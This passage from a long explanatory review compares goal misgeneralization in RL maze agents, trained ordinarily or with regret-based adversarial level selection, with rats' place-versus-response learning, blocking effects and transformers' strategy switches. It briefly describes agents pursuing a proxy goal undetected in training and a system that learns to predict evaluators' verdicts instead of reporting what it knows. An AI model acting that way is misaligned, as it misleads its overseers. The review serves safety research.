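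The proof constructs that policy. In non-distinguishing levels, the policy pursues the proxy and, by definition, loses nothing. In distinguishing levels, it can lose at most 1, so its average loss in training is at most α, which is within the tolerance. After training, it loses more than C in a share β of the levels. The theorem proves only that training could end with such a policy, and whether it does depends on the learner's inductive bias.

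The second theorem is that every policy within ε of the minimax regret optimum also comes within ε of the best possible average reward after training, on any mixture of the allowed levels. If policies can observe the whole level, some policy is best in every level, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that optimum therefore has a regret of at most ε on any mixture of levels. Conversely, a policy within ε of the best on every possible mixture is an approximate minimax regret policy.

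Both approaches can leave small losses uncorrected. If a detour like that of the three mice reduced the score by 0.01 points in each trial where it occurred, even the worst-case regret would be only 0.01, and the detour could survive either kind of training. A designer who objects to the detour itself would have to increase the penalty for it.

An opponent that picked the levels with the lowest reward would be less useful. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried this, and the opponent collected mostly unsolvable mazes. Under most training conditions, walls cut the mouse off from the cheese in about 80% of the stored mazes, compared with 18% of ordinary mazes with the cheese in the corner. The agents learned almost nothing, even about mazes with the cheese in its usual place. An unsolvable maze has zero regret because no policy could do better there, so selecting for high regret doesn't favor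 it.

### How many distinguishing levels do agents need?

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested both kinds of training in three maze environments, each on a 13 × 13 grid. In the first, the cheese was usually in the top left corner. In the second, it usually lay on a dish, and touching the dish ended the episode, so a mouse that went to an empty dish got nothing. The third was a version of keys and chests, with three keys and ten chests in ordinary levels, and ten keys and three chests in distinguishing ones. They varied the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10%, and also ran training at 0% and 100%.

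Ordinary training drew levels at random from this mixture. The corner and keys-and-chests agents pursued the proxy unless at least about 10% of the levels were distinguishing, while for the dish agents about 1% was enough to prevent this. All of these agents did well in ordinary levels, so their training performance did not reveal which ones were pursuing the proxy.

The researchers used two existing methods for regret-based training. In both, a program called the adversary selects training levels and keeps a collection of 4,096 levels with high estimated regret. In one method, the adversary can only replay levels that have already come up at random. In the other, it also makes edited copies of them, for example by moving walls. If the agent ignores cheese outside the corner, mazes with cheese elsewhere have high regret, so they accumulate in the collection and the agent practises on them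 more often.

In the corner environment, every regret-based method produced agents that went to the cheese when 1% of the training levels were distinguishing, and some methods worked with even fewer. The editing adversary was most powerful when combined with an exact calculation of the best possible reward. This combination worked in all three environments at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels the researchers tested, down to one level in 100,000.

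Longer ordinary training is a poor substitute for regret-based methods. In the dish environment, when 0.1% of levels were distinguishing, agents gradually stopped misgeneralizing as ordinary training continued past 200 million steps. When the share was smaller, even 1.5 billion steps did not match what most regret-based methods achieved in 200 million.

Salience also affects how many distinguishing levels an agent needs. The agent in the dish environment received the maze as a stack of grids, and the researchers marked the dish's position in six of them but the cheese's in only one. When they marked each object in just one grid, ordinary training became fairly robust even with few distinguishing levels. Marking the dish in more grids made the agent much more likely to pursue it. Regret-based training was much less sensitive to the number of grids that marked the dish.

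The required share varies between environments. In CoinRun 2% was enough, but the share needed in the corner environment was five times higher. Langosco and colleagues did not test shares between 0 and 2%, so the threshold for CoinRun is unknown. The mouse experiments do not help estimate the required share, because Kleinknecht and colleagues used either no distinguishing trials or a task in which half the trials penalised a fixed turn.

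### Where regret-based training fell short

The guarantee applies to a perfect adversary, but the adversaries in the experiments were limited by the levels they could find. When distinguishing levels were very rare, an adversary that could only replay old levels rarely had one to use. The editing adversary in the main experiments could copy a distinguishing level but could not turn an ordinary level into one, so it could add distinguishing levels only if the training mixture already contained some. In a further experiment, the researchers let it move the cheese, and the agents then learned the intended goal even when the original mixture contained no distinguishing levels.

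Regret was also hard to estimate, because the best possible reward usually can't be calculated outside a simple maze. The practical version of each method instead used the highest reward the agent had ever achieved in that level. This estimate worked badly in keys and chests, where the editing adversary using it produced worse agents than ordinary training did. An agent that wastes time on surplus keys may never discover how quickly it could have opened the few chests. Its best past result is then as poor as its latest one, so the estimated regret is close to zero although the true regret is large.

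The researchers also tested individual agents in 122 copies of one maze that differed only in the position of the cheese. Some agents went to the cheese in most positions but failed in a few, so a good average score did not mean that an agent would pursue the cheese everywhere.

The guarantee weakens further if the agent can't observe everything about its level. Suppose two levels look identical but the reward is on the left in one and on the right in the other. No policy can be best in both, so some regret is unavoidable. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024), in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, point out that once an agent has reached the lowest achievable worst-case regret, the adversary will keep choosing levels where no improvement is possible. Learning then stagnates, even if the agent could still improve on other levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues think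 refining the objective in a similar way to Beukman's group could deal with this.

### Who finds the cases where the rules disagree?

An experimenter must suspect that the rat might be learning a turn before thinking to vary the start in a plus-maze, and CoinRun's designers would have to think of moving the coin. Regret-based training removes the need to identify the proxy in advance, but the adversary must be able to find or build levels that expose it, so somebody still has to decide what can vary. If every maze in the training mixture has its cheese in the corner, an adversary that can move walls but not cheese will never produce a maze that shows the mouse is heading for the corner rather than the cheese.

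A case that distinguishes between possible rules is easy to find if the rules are simple enough to write down. Shah and colleagues describe an assistant that learns to book flights from the choices of a traveller called Alice, who dislikes stops most, then night flights, then high prices. In both training examples, Alice takes a non-stop night flight over flights with a stop. An assistant that has learned correctly scores each flight −1 for each unit of cost, −5 for each stop and −3 for flying at night. But weights of +1, −5 and +2 predict the same choices in both examples, and an assistant with those weights would book expensive night flights. One choice between two non-stop flights at the same price, one by day and one by night, would distinguish the two assistants. But nobody can list the rules that a large neural network might have learned.

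Another approach lets the agent look for the ambiguity itself. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper named after the game, describes an agent that first trained with the coin always on the right, then continued to learn in levels with the coin elsewhere and no information about rewards. It used the new levels to separate "go right" from "get the coin" and learned to collect the coin. This could save designers from rewarding every level that distinguishes the two goals, but they still had to supply levels in which the coin was not on the right. Observations alone also cannot establish which goal the designers meant.

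If no distinguishing levels are available before an agent goes into use, Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest other methods, such as training the agent to notice unfamiliar situations and ask an expert. They also assume that the reward is correct in the rare levels the adversary finds. A game can meet this condition because its program tracks where the coin is, but human judges may not be able to.

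*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) examines such a case, in which trainers want an AI system to report honestly what it knows. Suppose they reward every answer that their evaluators judge to be true. If the evaluators make no mistakes during training, answering honestly and predicting their verdict earn the same reward, and the system may learn either. To distinguish the two, the trainers need questions that the evaluators get wrong, but if the same evaluators score the answers, they will reward the wrong one.

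## Do longer training and stress change which rule controls behaviour?

An animal can switch rules during training even if no training trial distinguishes between them. In the dual-solution task, the start and the food stay in the same places, so extra runs give the rat no evidence about whether to follow place or turn. Yet rats given the probe late in training often choose differently from rats given it early.

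### From place to response

According to *Place vs. Response Learning*, most rats went to the food's old location after a little training and repeated their turn after a lot of it. Ritchie and colleagues reported this shift in 1950, and Hicks reported it again in 1964. Hull's theory explains why the rats later repeat their turn. Each rewarded run strengthens the turning habit, so a habit too weak to control the rat after a few runs may control it after many. The theory does not explain why the rat goes to the food's old location early in training.

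Tolman had also expected repetition to matter. In 1948 he listed four conditions that seemed to give a rat a narrow strip-map instead of a broad one: brain damage, too few surrounding cues, too many repetitions of the trained path, and too much motivation or frustration.

*Inactivation of Hippocampus or Caudate-Nucleus with Lidocaine Differentially Affects Expression of Place* (Packard and McGaugh, 1996) is the best-known demonstration of the shift, and it also showed what happens to the earlier rule. Rats made four runs a day for 14 days from the same start box to the same baited arm. Each rat had one probe trial from the opposite side on day 8, after 28 runs, and another on day 16, after 56.

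Three minutes before each probe, the experimenters injected either saline or lidocaine into both sides of the rat's brain. Lidocaine is a local anaesthetic that briefly silences neurons. Some rats received the injection in the hippocampus and others in the outer part of the caudate nucleus, a region later papers call the dorsolateral striatum.

| Injection before the probe | Day 8 | Day 16 |
|---|---|---|
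| Saline | Place | Response |
| Lidocaine in the hippocampus | No preference | Response |
| Lidocaine in the caudate nucleus | Place | Place |

The rats that received saline shifted from the place rule to the response rule. On day 16, however, rats whose caudate nucleus had been silenced with lidocaine still went to the place where they had eaten. Rats can't learn the location of food from three minutes of lidocaine, so these rats must have known it already. The extra week of training had changed which rule controlled the rats' behaviour without erasing the old one.

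On day 8, by contrast, rats with a silenced hippocampus showed no preference for either rule, which suggests that their turning habit was still weak. If knowledge of the place had been holding back a strong habit, most of them should have turned. Packard and McGaugh concluded that rats acquire the place rule faster than the response rule when they can see cues around the maze.

In 1999 Packard changed the timing of the shift. After some of the early training sessions, he injected rats with glutamate, the brain's main excitatory neurotransmitter, in one of the same two structures. Rats injected in the hippocampus still mostly chose the place on day 16, while rats injected in the caudate nucleus mostly repeated their turn as early as day 8. The injections came after the day's runs, so they can't have affected how well the rats saw or moved during those runs. They presumably strengthened the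 memory that the injected structure was forming. All the rats had made the same number of runs for the same food, so the number of runs doesn't determine when the shift happens. The timing seems to depend on the relative strength of the two memories.

The other tasks a rat is doing also affect which strategy it uses. In 2013, Gardner and colleagues gave rats a second problem during maze training that required them to remember information briefly. These rats did not shift to the response strategy.

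### Two systems in one brain

Experiments with the single-solution tasks also suggest that the two kinds of learning depend on different brain regions. Damage to the hippocampus slows learning of the place task but not the response task, while damage to the dorsolateral striatum slows learning of only the response task. Both tasks require the rat to be hungry, see the room and run, so a general impairment would have affected both. In some experiments, rats with a silenced hippocampus learned the response task faster than intact rats, so the two systems seem to compete as well as work in parallel.

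The division is not exact. *Integrating cortico-limbic-basal ganglia architectures for learning model-based and model-free navigation strategies* describes an experiment in which Botreau and Gisquet-Verrier damaged either the outer or the inner part of the dorsal striatum in some rats and trained them to find a hidden platform in water. When the rats started from a new position, they split between place and response strategies in the same ratio as undamaged rats. The review also notes that an animal can use places without a map, by recognising where it is and making the movement that worked there before. Such an animal would have to relearn its movements if the goal moved, just as a response learner would.

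An old rule can also survive after a newer one of the same kind takes control of behaviour. In 2012 Smith and colleagues used light to switch off part of the prefrontal cortex in rats that had a strong turning habit in a T-maze, and the rats stopped following the habit. After the rats had formed a new turning habit, switching the region off again made the new habit disappear and the old one return.

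Geerts, Chersi and colleagues (2020), in *A general model of hippocampal and dorsal striatal learning and decision making*, built an RL agent with two parallel systems to see whether this arrangement would produce the shift. The system that represents the striatum is model-free. It learns which movements have paid off when landmarks are to the agent's left, right, front or back. The system that represents the hippocampus learns where the agent tends to go from each location. For two locations s and s′ it stores

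M(s, s′) = E[Σ γ^t · 1(s_t = s′)]

where 1(s_t = s′) equals 1 if the agent is at s′ after t steps and 0 otherwise. M is therefore the expected number of future visits to s′, with later visits counting for less. To find the value of s, the system multiplies M(s, s′) by the reward at s′ and adds up the results for all locations. Suppose the food is two steps from the junction, γ is 0.9 and the agent always goes to the food. M is then 0.81, and food worth 1 makes the junction worth 0.81. If the food becomes worthless, the junction's value drops to 0 at once. This is why the model also reproduces the plus-maze results of Kosaki and colleagues, in which rats that were full of chocolate pellets tended to repeat their turn.

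The agent gives more weight to whichever system has recently made smaller prediction errors. At first this is the hippocampal system, because the agent explores the maze before it finds any food. The striatal system needs rewards to learn from, and its errors shrink as training continues. Once the two systems are about equally reliable, a built-in bias towards the one that needs less computation makes the striatal system dominant. When Geerts and colleagues partly switched off one system or the other, the agent behaved like the rats that had received lidocaine.

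The modellers built that bias into the model. Without it, two equally reliable systems would have roughly equal influence. The model therefore shows that a preference for the system that needs less computation could produce the shift, but it isn't evidence that rats have such a preference.

Longer training can also make the more useful rule dominant. In a water-maze experiment by Pearce and colleagues, the experimenters moved a hidden platform and a landmark before each session of four trials, keeping the landmark in the same position relative to the platform. Intact rats began a session by searching around the platform's previous location, so on the first trial they did worse than rats with a damaged hippocampus. In Geerts and colleagues' model of this task, the agent came to rely more on the landmark over many sessions, because the landmark's position relative to the platform stayed the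 same while the platform's location changed. Control again passed to the striatal system, but here that system had learned the rule that worked across sessions.

### Where the shift fails or runs backwards

In *Knockdown of zif268 in the Posterior Dorsolateral Striatum Does Not Enduringly Disrupt*, Cahill, Vousden and colleagues (2018) trained 12 rats on Packard and McGaugh's schedule but did not find the shift from place to response. About as many rats used the place strategy as the response strategy at the first probe, and the proportions were the same at the second. Yet eight of the 12 rats had changed strategy in between, so four must have switched in each direction. If every rat had chosen at random both times, about six would have changed. One probe trial per rat is therefore a poor predictor of that rat's strategy a week later, even when the group average is steady.

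Cahill and colleagues then trained another 16 rats for 21 days, or 84 runs, 50% more than Packard and McGaugh's rats had made. A significant majority chose the place. Many objects surrounded this maze, which favours place learning, but Packard and McGaugh's rats could also see cues around theirs.

The time between runs may account for part of the difference. *Place vs. Response Learning* reports that rats learn the place task quickly when trials are 30 seconds apart and slowly when they are 15 to 30 minutes apart, but learn the response task better with the longer intervals. Cahill and colleagues left 30 seconds between runs, which should have helped place learning. In *Reversal Learning and Associative Memory Impairments in a BACHD Rat Model*, Abada, Nguyen and colleagues (2013) gave rats only one run a day, with food and their home cage as the reward. At the first probe, after seven runs,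 the rats had no preference for place, and many repeated their turn. Packard and McGaugh's rats made more than seven runs in their first two days. Abada and colleagues' later probes cannot show the effect of longer training, because the researchers had moved the reward to the opposite arm by then.

In water mazes the order is often reversed. Rats may have no preference at first, or they may start by repeating a turn and switch to going to a place after more training. Whyte's rats followed this second pattern on the ordinary probe, but the other probes suggested that they had learned to head in a constant direction, so some of the late "place learning" in water mazes may be direction learning.

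*Place vs. Response Learning* suggests that the stress of swimming partly explains why rats in water start by repeating a turn rather than heading for a place. If so, they might switch to heading for the place as they get used to the water. Alternatively, the turn may be easier to learn in some mazes. An experimenter could distinguish these explanations by letting rats get used to swimming in a different pool before training.

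The evidence for the classic shift also comes mainly from male rats. Korol and colleagues found that female rats mostly used the place strategy when their estrogen was high and the response strategy when it was low. Other laboratories found that females had no preference at any stage of their cycle, although males in the same experiments had one. Men and women do not differ significantly in the strategies they choose on a range of similar tasks.

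### Hunger and stress

Tolman's list also included strong motivation. In 1955 Jerome Bruner, Jean Matter and Miriam Papanek tested whether hunger narrows what a rat learns. Their rats ran through a series of choice points after either 12 or 36 hours without food. The brightness of the doors showed which side was correct, and the correct side also alternated between left and right, so either cue was enough. The researchers then removed the difference in brightness and found that the rats trained after 12 hours without food had learned more about the alternation than the hungrier rats.

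The hungrier rats had mastered the same task but had learned less that could help them when it changed. This fits Tolman's idea of a strip-map. However, the experiment compared two cues along a route, so it does not show that hunger shifts rats from a place rule to a response rule. Later plus-maze research has mostly used stress and anxiety instead of hunger.

*Impaired Spatial Memory and Enhanced Habit Memory in a Rat Model* used a severe stress procedure. The experimenters kept rats in a plastic cone for two hours, forced them to swim for 20 minutes, gave them 15 minutes to recover and then exposed them to ether until they were unconscious. A week later, six stressed rats and six unstressed rats began the place task, and another six of each began the response task. All the rats made six runs a day for 12 days.

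The stressed rats made fewer correct choices than the others on the first three days of the place task, but more on days 3 to 5 of the response task. After that, they did not differ significantly from the others in either task. Stress slowed learning of the place rule and sped up learning of the response rule, but it did not prevent the rats from learning either one.

This design rules out reduced hunger or confusion alone as the explanation, because either should have made the stressed rats do worse in both tasks. The groups were small, though, and the comparisons for individual days did not correct for the number of days. Because each task had only one solution, the experiment also does not show which rule a stressed rat would choose if both worked.

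In other experiments with the dual-solution task, rats were more likely to repeat their turn if experimenters had restrained them, exposed them to the smell of a predator, or played a tone that the rats had learned to associate with a shock. Drugs that cause anxiety had the same effect, even when experimenters injected them only into the basolateral amygdala, a region involved in emotion. When experimenters silenced this region, the smell of a predator no longer improved response learning. The amygdala is therefore necessary for this kind of stress to change learning, although rats can learn both tasks without it.

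Stress may make rats rely on habit indirectly, by temporarily weakening the hippocampal system that competes with it. Anxiety-causing drugs slow learning of the place task at doses similar to those that speed up learning of the response task. Weakening the hippocampal system could be enough to give the turn more influence, much as lidocaine in the hippocampus did.

Stress does not always change which rule an animal follows. In *Spatial learning of female mice*, mice learned to leave a board through a hole marked by a bottle. When the experimenters moved the bottle to the opposite side, 70 to 80% of the unstressed mice still went to the original hole. Neither stress nor the stage of the estrous cycle changed how many did so.

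### Networks that change strategy during training

Artificial neural networks can also switch between two adequate strategies as training continues. The clearest examples come from transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer processes a sequence, such as a passage of text, and components called attention heads combine information from different positions in the sequence. The network can answer a question using examples in the sequence (in-context learning) or using what training has stored in its weights, the adjustable numbers that determine what it computes (in-weights learning).

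*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) uses a task that both strategies could solve. Each training sequence contained two images of handwritten characters with their labels, followed by a third image that the network had to label. One of the first two always showed the same character as the third, and each of the 12,800 characters kept the same label throughout training. The network could therefore copy the label from the matching example or remember it from earlier sequences.

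The equivalent of a probe trial swapped the labels of two characters. Suppose character X had label 24 in training and character Y had label 25. In the test, the examples paired X with 25 and Y with 24, and the network then had to label another X. A network that copied the label from the examples would answer 25, while one that used the label learned in training would answer 24.

Early in training, the network copied labels from the examples. Between about 3 million and 20 million sequences, it used both copying and memory, relying steadily more on memory. By the end, it gave the remembered label in the swap test. It had also lost the ability to copy. Its accuracy fell back to chance on unfamiliar labels, where only the examples could supply the answer.

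Further tests showed that the network's final strategy was to pick out the remembered label from those in front of it. It was right 98.7% of the time even when the correct label appeared next to the wrong image. When that label was missing from the sequence, the network did little better than chance, so it wasn't relying on memory alone. As with Whyte's rats, the researchers found a third rule only because they ran more than one kind of probe.

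They traced the change to the first of the network's two layers. Replacing the second layer with its final version hardly changed the network's behaviour at any point after the early learning phase. When they held the first layer fixed at a particular point in training, the network kept the strategy it had at that point. So the two strategies shared the second layer but needed the first layer to do different things.

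This sharing helped the earlier strategy appear. When Singh and colleagues trained a new network on data that required copying, it learned very slowly, but it learned quickly when they gave it the second layer of a network that had finished the original training. Learning the memory strategy, which eventually took over, had produced a component that was also useful for copying.

To explain the order, Singh and colleagues proposed a simplified model of the network's loss, the error that training tries to reduce:

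L = (L_copy + μ) × L_memory + αC

L_copy and L_memory are the errors of the two strategies, and C is large when both strategies are present. The constant μ sets how much worse copying is in the long run, and α sets how strongly the strategies compete. Copying requires adjusting fewer quantities, so the model learns it first and L_copy falls almost to zero. If μ is above zero, the loss is still about μ × L_memory, so training continues to improve memory, and competition then removes copying. If μ is zero, perfect copying already brings the loss to zero, so training does not push the model to switch.

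In the original data, the matching example was usually a different drawing of the same character, which made copying a little harder. The researchers tested a prediction from the model by making the two drawings identical, and the network kept copying to the end of training. The same change preserved copying in a larger, 12-layer network. A small difference in how well the two strategies worked had determined which one the network was using at the end of training.

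Other work suggests that the pattern does not depend on this circuit. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) reports similar switches in several tasks, including one in which a one-layer transformer never forms the attention heads that usually support copying. The paper attributes the switches to a trade-off between a solution's loss and its complexity. A network may first learn a simple general solution, then replace it with a more complex one that memorises the training cases and has a lower loss.

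A network can memorise cases only if they recur. In its main experiments, *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) gives each example sequence its own rule for assigning labels. With 200,000 batches of 2,048 sequences, training involves about 410 million rules, far too many for the network to store. To study the switch to memorising, researchers need a setting in which each input always has the same label.

The switch can also go the other way. Ku, Griffiths and Chan (2025), in *An evolutionary perspective on modes of learning in Transformers*, varied how stable a task was during training and how reliable the examples in each sequence were. They measured a network's strategy with tests in which the examples and the training task implied different answers:

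S = E_weights / (E_context + E_weights)

E_context is the network's error when the examples are treated as correct, and E_weights is its error when the training task is treated as correct. A score near 1 means the network follows the examples, and a score near 0 means it follows its weights.

In one task, the network had to classify handwritten characters. When the true labels never changed, it relied on the examples at first and gradually came to rely on its weights instead. In the other task, each sequence gave ten points on a wave, and the network had to predict another point. When the wave's height and position drifted at a moderate rate during training, the network first relied on its weights and only later learned to use the ten points.

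Ku and colleagues explain both results by distinguishing how hard a strategy is to learn from how well it eventually works. The easier strategy appears first, and the better one tends to replace it if training lasts long enough. When the character labels were perfectly stable and the examples were always correct, both strategies worked equally well, and the network still relied on the examples at the end of training. The researchers suggest that the alternative may have been too hard to learn.

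### How close is the match?

Rats in the plus-maze and transformers in the character task usually move from a rule that uses the current surroundings to one that repeats a stored answer, and ordinary training trials do not show the change. Both sometimes move in the opposite direction. Ku and colleagues' explanation might also apply to the rats. A turn could be easier to learn in a water maze and a place easier to learn in a furnished room, so the rule that appears first would differ.

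The rats still had their place rule after they switched to turning, and silencing one brain region brought it back. In the small transformer, however, the new strategy took over components that the old one needed, and copying disappeared. Disabling an AI system's later behaviour might therefore fail to restore the earlier one. Keeping a saved copy of the earlier network would be a safer fallback.

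The switch may also have different causes in animals and neural networks. Singh and colleagues could prevent it in networks by removing the later strategy's small advantage. In the dual-solution task, both rules lead to the same food by the same route, so turning earns no obvious extra reward. Turning may take less effort or attention, as Geerts and colleagues assume. Ordinary training doesn't penalize a network for the computation it performs, so an AI agent might have no similar reason to change.

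These transformers were also learning to predict labels, not to pursue rewards. Copying and remembering are two ways of finding the same answer, much as going to a place and making a turn can be two ways of reaching the same food. The closest result for an agent's goal comes from Abdel Sadek and colleagues' mazes with a dish. When a few levels had the cheese away from the dish, agents gradually stopped going to the dish with longer training. That fits the transformer results, since going to the cheese earned slightly more on average. It does not show what longer training would do if the two goals always earned the same.

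Hunger and stress have no tested counterpart in AI. No study seems to have trained agents on two equally rewarded goals, varied reward size or the amount of exploration, and then used a probe to see which goal the agents had adopted.

Reward size is the obvious candidate for hunger, but the comparison is not straightforward. Multiplying every reward by ten does not change which policy earns the most. It can still matter, because many RL algorithms add a bonus for acting unpredictably, which encourages exploration. They maximise

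E[total reward] + βH

where H measures how random the agent's actions are and β sets the size of the bonus. Multiplying the rewards by ten then has the same effect on the best policy as dividing β by ten, and in both cases the agent explores less. Reward size and exploration are therefore partly the same setting, and an experiment would have to take care to separate them.

Hull's theory suggests that increasing drive would only exaggerate an existing preference. If two habits have strengths of 0.6 and 0.5, doubling the drive from 1 to 2 doubles the gap between them from 0.1 to 0.2, but the same habit stays ahead. This is still worth testing, because hunger affected what Bruner and colleagues' rats had learned about the second cue. An agent that explores less might similarly settle on the first goal that earns full reward and learn little about the other. But more exploration alone would not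 separate the goals if the cheese were in the corner in every training level.

Stress is harder to imitate because it seems to weaken one of a rat's two systems more than the other. Most RL agents are a single network trained by one algorithm, with no separate place system to weaken. The agent of Geerts and colleagues does have two systems, so researchers could weaken the hippocampal one during training as well as before the probe.

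## Does earlier training shape what is learned later?

A rat that has already learned which way to turn may learn less about where the food is than a rat that learns both at once. Psychologists have studied such effects since the 1960s. These effects matter for AI because each stage of a language model's training starts from a network that earlier stages have shaped.

### Blocking and surprise

Leon Kamin paired white noise with an electric shock until rats were afraid of the noise. He then switched on a light together with the noise and followed both with the shock. The light predicted the shock every time, yet the rats showed little fear when the light came on alone. Kamin wrote that learning about one element "might block conditioning to a new, superimposed element", and psychologists now call the effect blocking. According to *Selectivity in associative learning*, researchers have also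 found it with food rewards, with tastes that make animals ill, in spatial tasks and in people's judgments of cause and effect.

The noise had already led the rats to expect the shock, so the shock did not surprise them. Maes, Boddez and colleagues (2016), in *The Elusive Nature of the Blocking Effect*, credit blocking with showing theorists that surprise drives learning. In 1972 Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner expressed this idea as a rule for how much an animal learns on each trial:

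ΔV_i = α_i β (λ − ΣV)

V_i is how strongly cue i predicts the outcome, and ΔV_i is its change on this trial. α_i is the cue's salience, β is a learning rate that depends on the outcome, and λ is the total prediction that the outcome can support. ΣV is the sum of the predictions from all the cues present, so the bracket is the part of the outcome that the animal does not yet predict. V changes in proportion to the bracket for each cue present and stays the same for absent cues.

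Suppose λ is 10 and the noise and light are equally salient. Training with the noise alone raises its strength to 10. When the light is then added, the bracket is 10 − 10 = 0, so the light's strength stays at 0 however long training continues. If the rat is trained with both cues together from the start, they split the strength of 10 and end at 5 each, which psychologists call overshadowing. If the noise were three times as salient as the light, the noise would end at 7.5 and the light at 2.5.

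In Hull's formula for habit strength, each habit's growth depends on how far that habit alone is from its maximum, so the light would gain strength as fast with the noise as without it. The Rescorla-Wagner rule predicts blocking because growth depends on how far the combined strength of all the cues present is from the maximum.

Blocking is well known but can be hard to produce. Maes and colleagues ran 15 experiments on rodents and did not find it in any of them. They accepted that the effect exists but argued that nobody understands when to expect it. Soto replied in *Contemporary associative learning theory predicts failures to obtain blocking* that current theories do predict when it should fail. He proposed that it depends partly on whether the two cues belong to the same sense, but Maes, Krypotos and colleagues (2018) disputed this in *Failures to replicate blocking are surprising and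 informative*. So a failure to find blocking in a maze does not by itself show that rats learn about space in a special way.

### Blocking between landmarks

John O'Keefe and Lynn Nadel's 1978 theory of cognitive maps holds that a rat builds its map by exploring and adds whatever is new, even if it can already find the food. This implies that learning about one landmark should not block learning about another. *What Can We Learn About Navigation From Associative Learning?* (McGregor, 2020) reviews several experiments that contradict this prediction. In 1998 Roberts and Pearce taught rats to find a platform in a pool by a beacon attached to it, and only later let them see the room. These rats learned much less about the platform's position in the room than rats without the earlier training. *Blocking and unblocking in a navigation task* (Rodrigo, Arall and Chamizo, 2005) describes a similar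 result from 1997, in which rats that had learned to use three landmarks learned less about a fourth than rats trained with all four from the start.

The relative salience of two cues affects which one can block learning about the other. Male rats tend to navigate by the shape of an enclosure and females by landmarks. In a 2011 experiment, learning about a landmark hardly interfered with what males learned about shape, while females' learning about the landmark resisted interference from learning about shape.

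Sometimes a second cue helps learning instead, as when an inconspicuous landmark improves what rats learn about the shape of a pool. The Rescorla-Wagner rule does not predict this, but an experiment by Austen, Kosaki and McGregor suggests why it happens. Their rats learned to find a platform in one corner of a triangular pool, where both the walls and the landmarks identified the corner. In a round pool, the experimenters then reversed what the landmarks signalled for some of the rats. Back in the triangle without landmarks, these rats were worse at choosing the corner by its walls, although what the walls signalled had never changed. Apparently the sight of the corner reminded them of the landmark. Miller and Shettleworth (2007) tried to explain why cues sometimes compete and sometimes help each other by combining an associative rule with a rule for choosing where to go, but McGregor notes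 that later experiments have not always confirmed their model's predictions.

Other studies have found no competition between cues. *Equidistant Landmarks Fail to Produce the Blocking Effect in Spatial Learning* reports that landmarks at equal distances did not produce blocking in healthy adults who searched a virtual pool. *Temporal and Spatial Contiguity Are Necessary for Competition Between Events* proposes that cues compete only if they are close together in time and space.

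### Learning a turn before a place

In *Place versus response learning revisited*, Brett Gibson and Sara Shettleworth tested whether learning which way to turn interferes with later learning which place to go to, an effect called blocking. Rats learned both rules well when they could use both from the start. But in three experiments designed to detect blocking, rats that had learned the turn first learned less about the place.

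McGregor cites the same work as showing little evidence that the two strategies compete. That fits the rats that learned both together, since neither strategy seems to have overshadowed the other, but it fits the blocking experiments less well. A rat may be able to learn two strategies at once and still neglect one if the other already gets it to the food.

An animal can also learn less about a cue because it was useless in earlier training. Gibson and Shettleworth (2003) had rats collect nuts from a container in a large arena. A beacon at the container did little to stop them learning where the container was. But rats that had first been trained to approach the beacon wherever it stood had trouble using the rest of the arena to find the nuts once the beacon was removed. They had learned to ignore cues that hadn't helped them find the nuts. Varied training can thus teach an animal to follow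 one cue but make another harder to learn about later.

Earlier training can likewise make useful cues easier to learn about. In 1999 Prados, Redhead and Pearce trained rats to find a platform marked by a stick. Four landmarks around the pool stayed in place for some rats and were rearranged after every trial for others. After the experimenters removed the stick, the rats trained with stable landmarks found the platform faster, even when the landmarks stood in a new arrangement. These rats had probably learned to pay attention to landmarks.

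### Training history and the brain

Earlier training can determine which brain regions a rat needs for a maze task. In a plus-maze, some rats learned to go to a place, some learned to approach a white flag wherever it stood, and others learned both tasks over the same period. The experimenter then damaged the hippocampus or the outer part of the dorsal striatum. Among rats that had learned one task, hippocampal damage impaired only the place task and striatal damage impaired only the flag task, which is the usual finding. Among rats that had learned both, damage to either region impaired both tasks. The usual finding therefore depends partly on the common practice of teaching each rat only one task.

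The order of the tasks mattered too. Undamaged rats that already knew the flag task performed almost at the required level on the place task from the first day. About a third of the rats that began with the flag task mastered it within five days, but none of the six undamaged rats that had learned the place task first mastered the flag task that quickly. The mice that had to find a moved platform also switched more easily from making a learned turn to going to a learned place than the other way round.

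These results seem to contradict Gibson and Shettleworth's, in which learning a response interfered with learning a place. Approaching a flag differs from making a turn, which may explain some of the discrepancy. It is also likely that the rat has nothing to correct during a blocking experiment, because the old rule still works. When the task changes from flag to place, the old rule starts to fail, and the surprise should promote new learning.

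Earlier training may also change how a rat behaves in a new maze without changing its score. In *Persistent Impact of Prior Experience on Spatial Learning* (Awh, Latimer and colleagues, 2024), ten rats practised on one maze and nine practised on two mazes with different rules. All of them then learned a plus-maze in which they had to visit the arms in the order 1, 2, 1, 3. The two groups earned rewards at about the same rate throughout, but they explored the new maze differently and still made different kinds of error after their performance had levelled off. Awh and colleagues think the groups relied on different memory strategies.

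Earlier training can also shape later learning outside mazes. NIDA's *Hot Off the Press* (2021) summarises a study of the lateral hypothalamus, a brain region best known for its role in feeding. In the study, earlier learning about rewards caused this region to take part when animals later learned to fear something.

### Training agents on one object and then another

An artificial agent's history is easier to control than a rat's, because a researcher can copy a trained network and give each copy a different second stage of training. Brown and Young did this in mazes on an 8 × 8 grid. Each episode used a new maze, in which each square had a one-in-five chance of being a wall. The agent received a reward of 1 for reaching a goal object and −0.1 for each step that did not reach one. The episode ended after 200 steps if the agent had not reached the goal.

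Each goal was a black, red or blue cross, diamond, plus or ring, giving 12 possible objects. Brown and Young trained one agent on each object for 3 million steps. They then made eight copies of each agent and trained each copy for another 3 million steps on a different red or black object. They left out blue in the second stage because red and blue each occupy one colour channel, so the results should have been equivalent. This gave them 12 agents with one stage of training and 96 with two. For their later analysis, they added 190 agents whose training mazes could also contain a distractor, an object that gave no reward, bringing the total to 298.

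Brown and Young placed the agents in mazes with two objects. They added the color green and two new shapes, a circle and a hollow diamond, which made 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. They tested each agent on every pair in 100 mazes and recorded which object it reached first, if either.

An agent that has only ever had one object to pursue has no obvious reason to choose consistently between two. It might go to crosses over rings, rings over pluses, and pluses over crosses. To check this, Brown and Young gave each object a score V, as chess federations do with players, and assumed that

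P(A before B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400))

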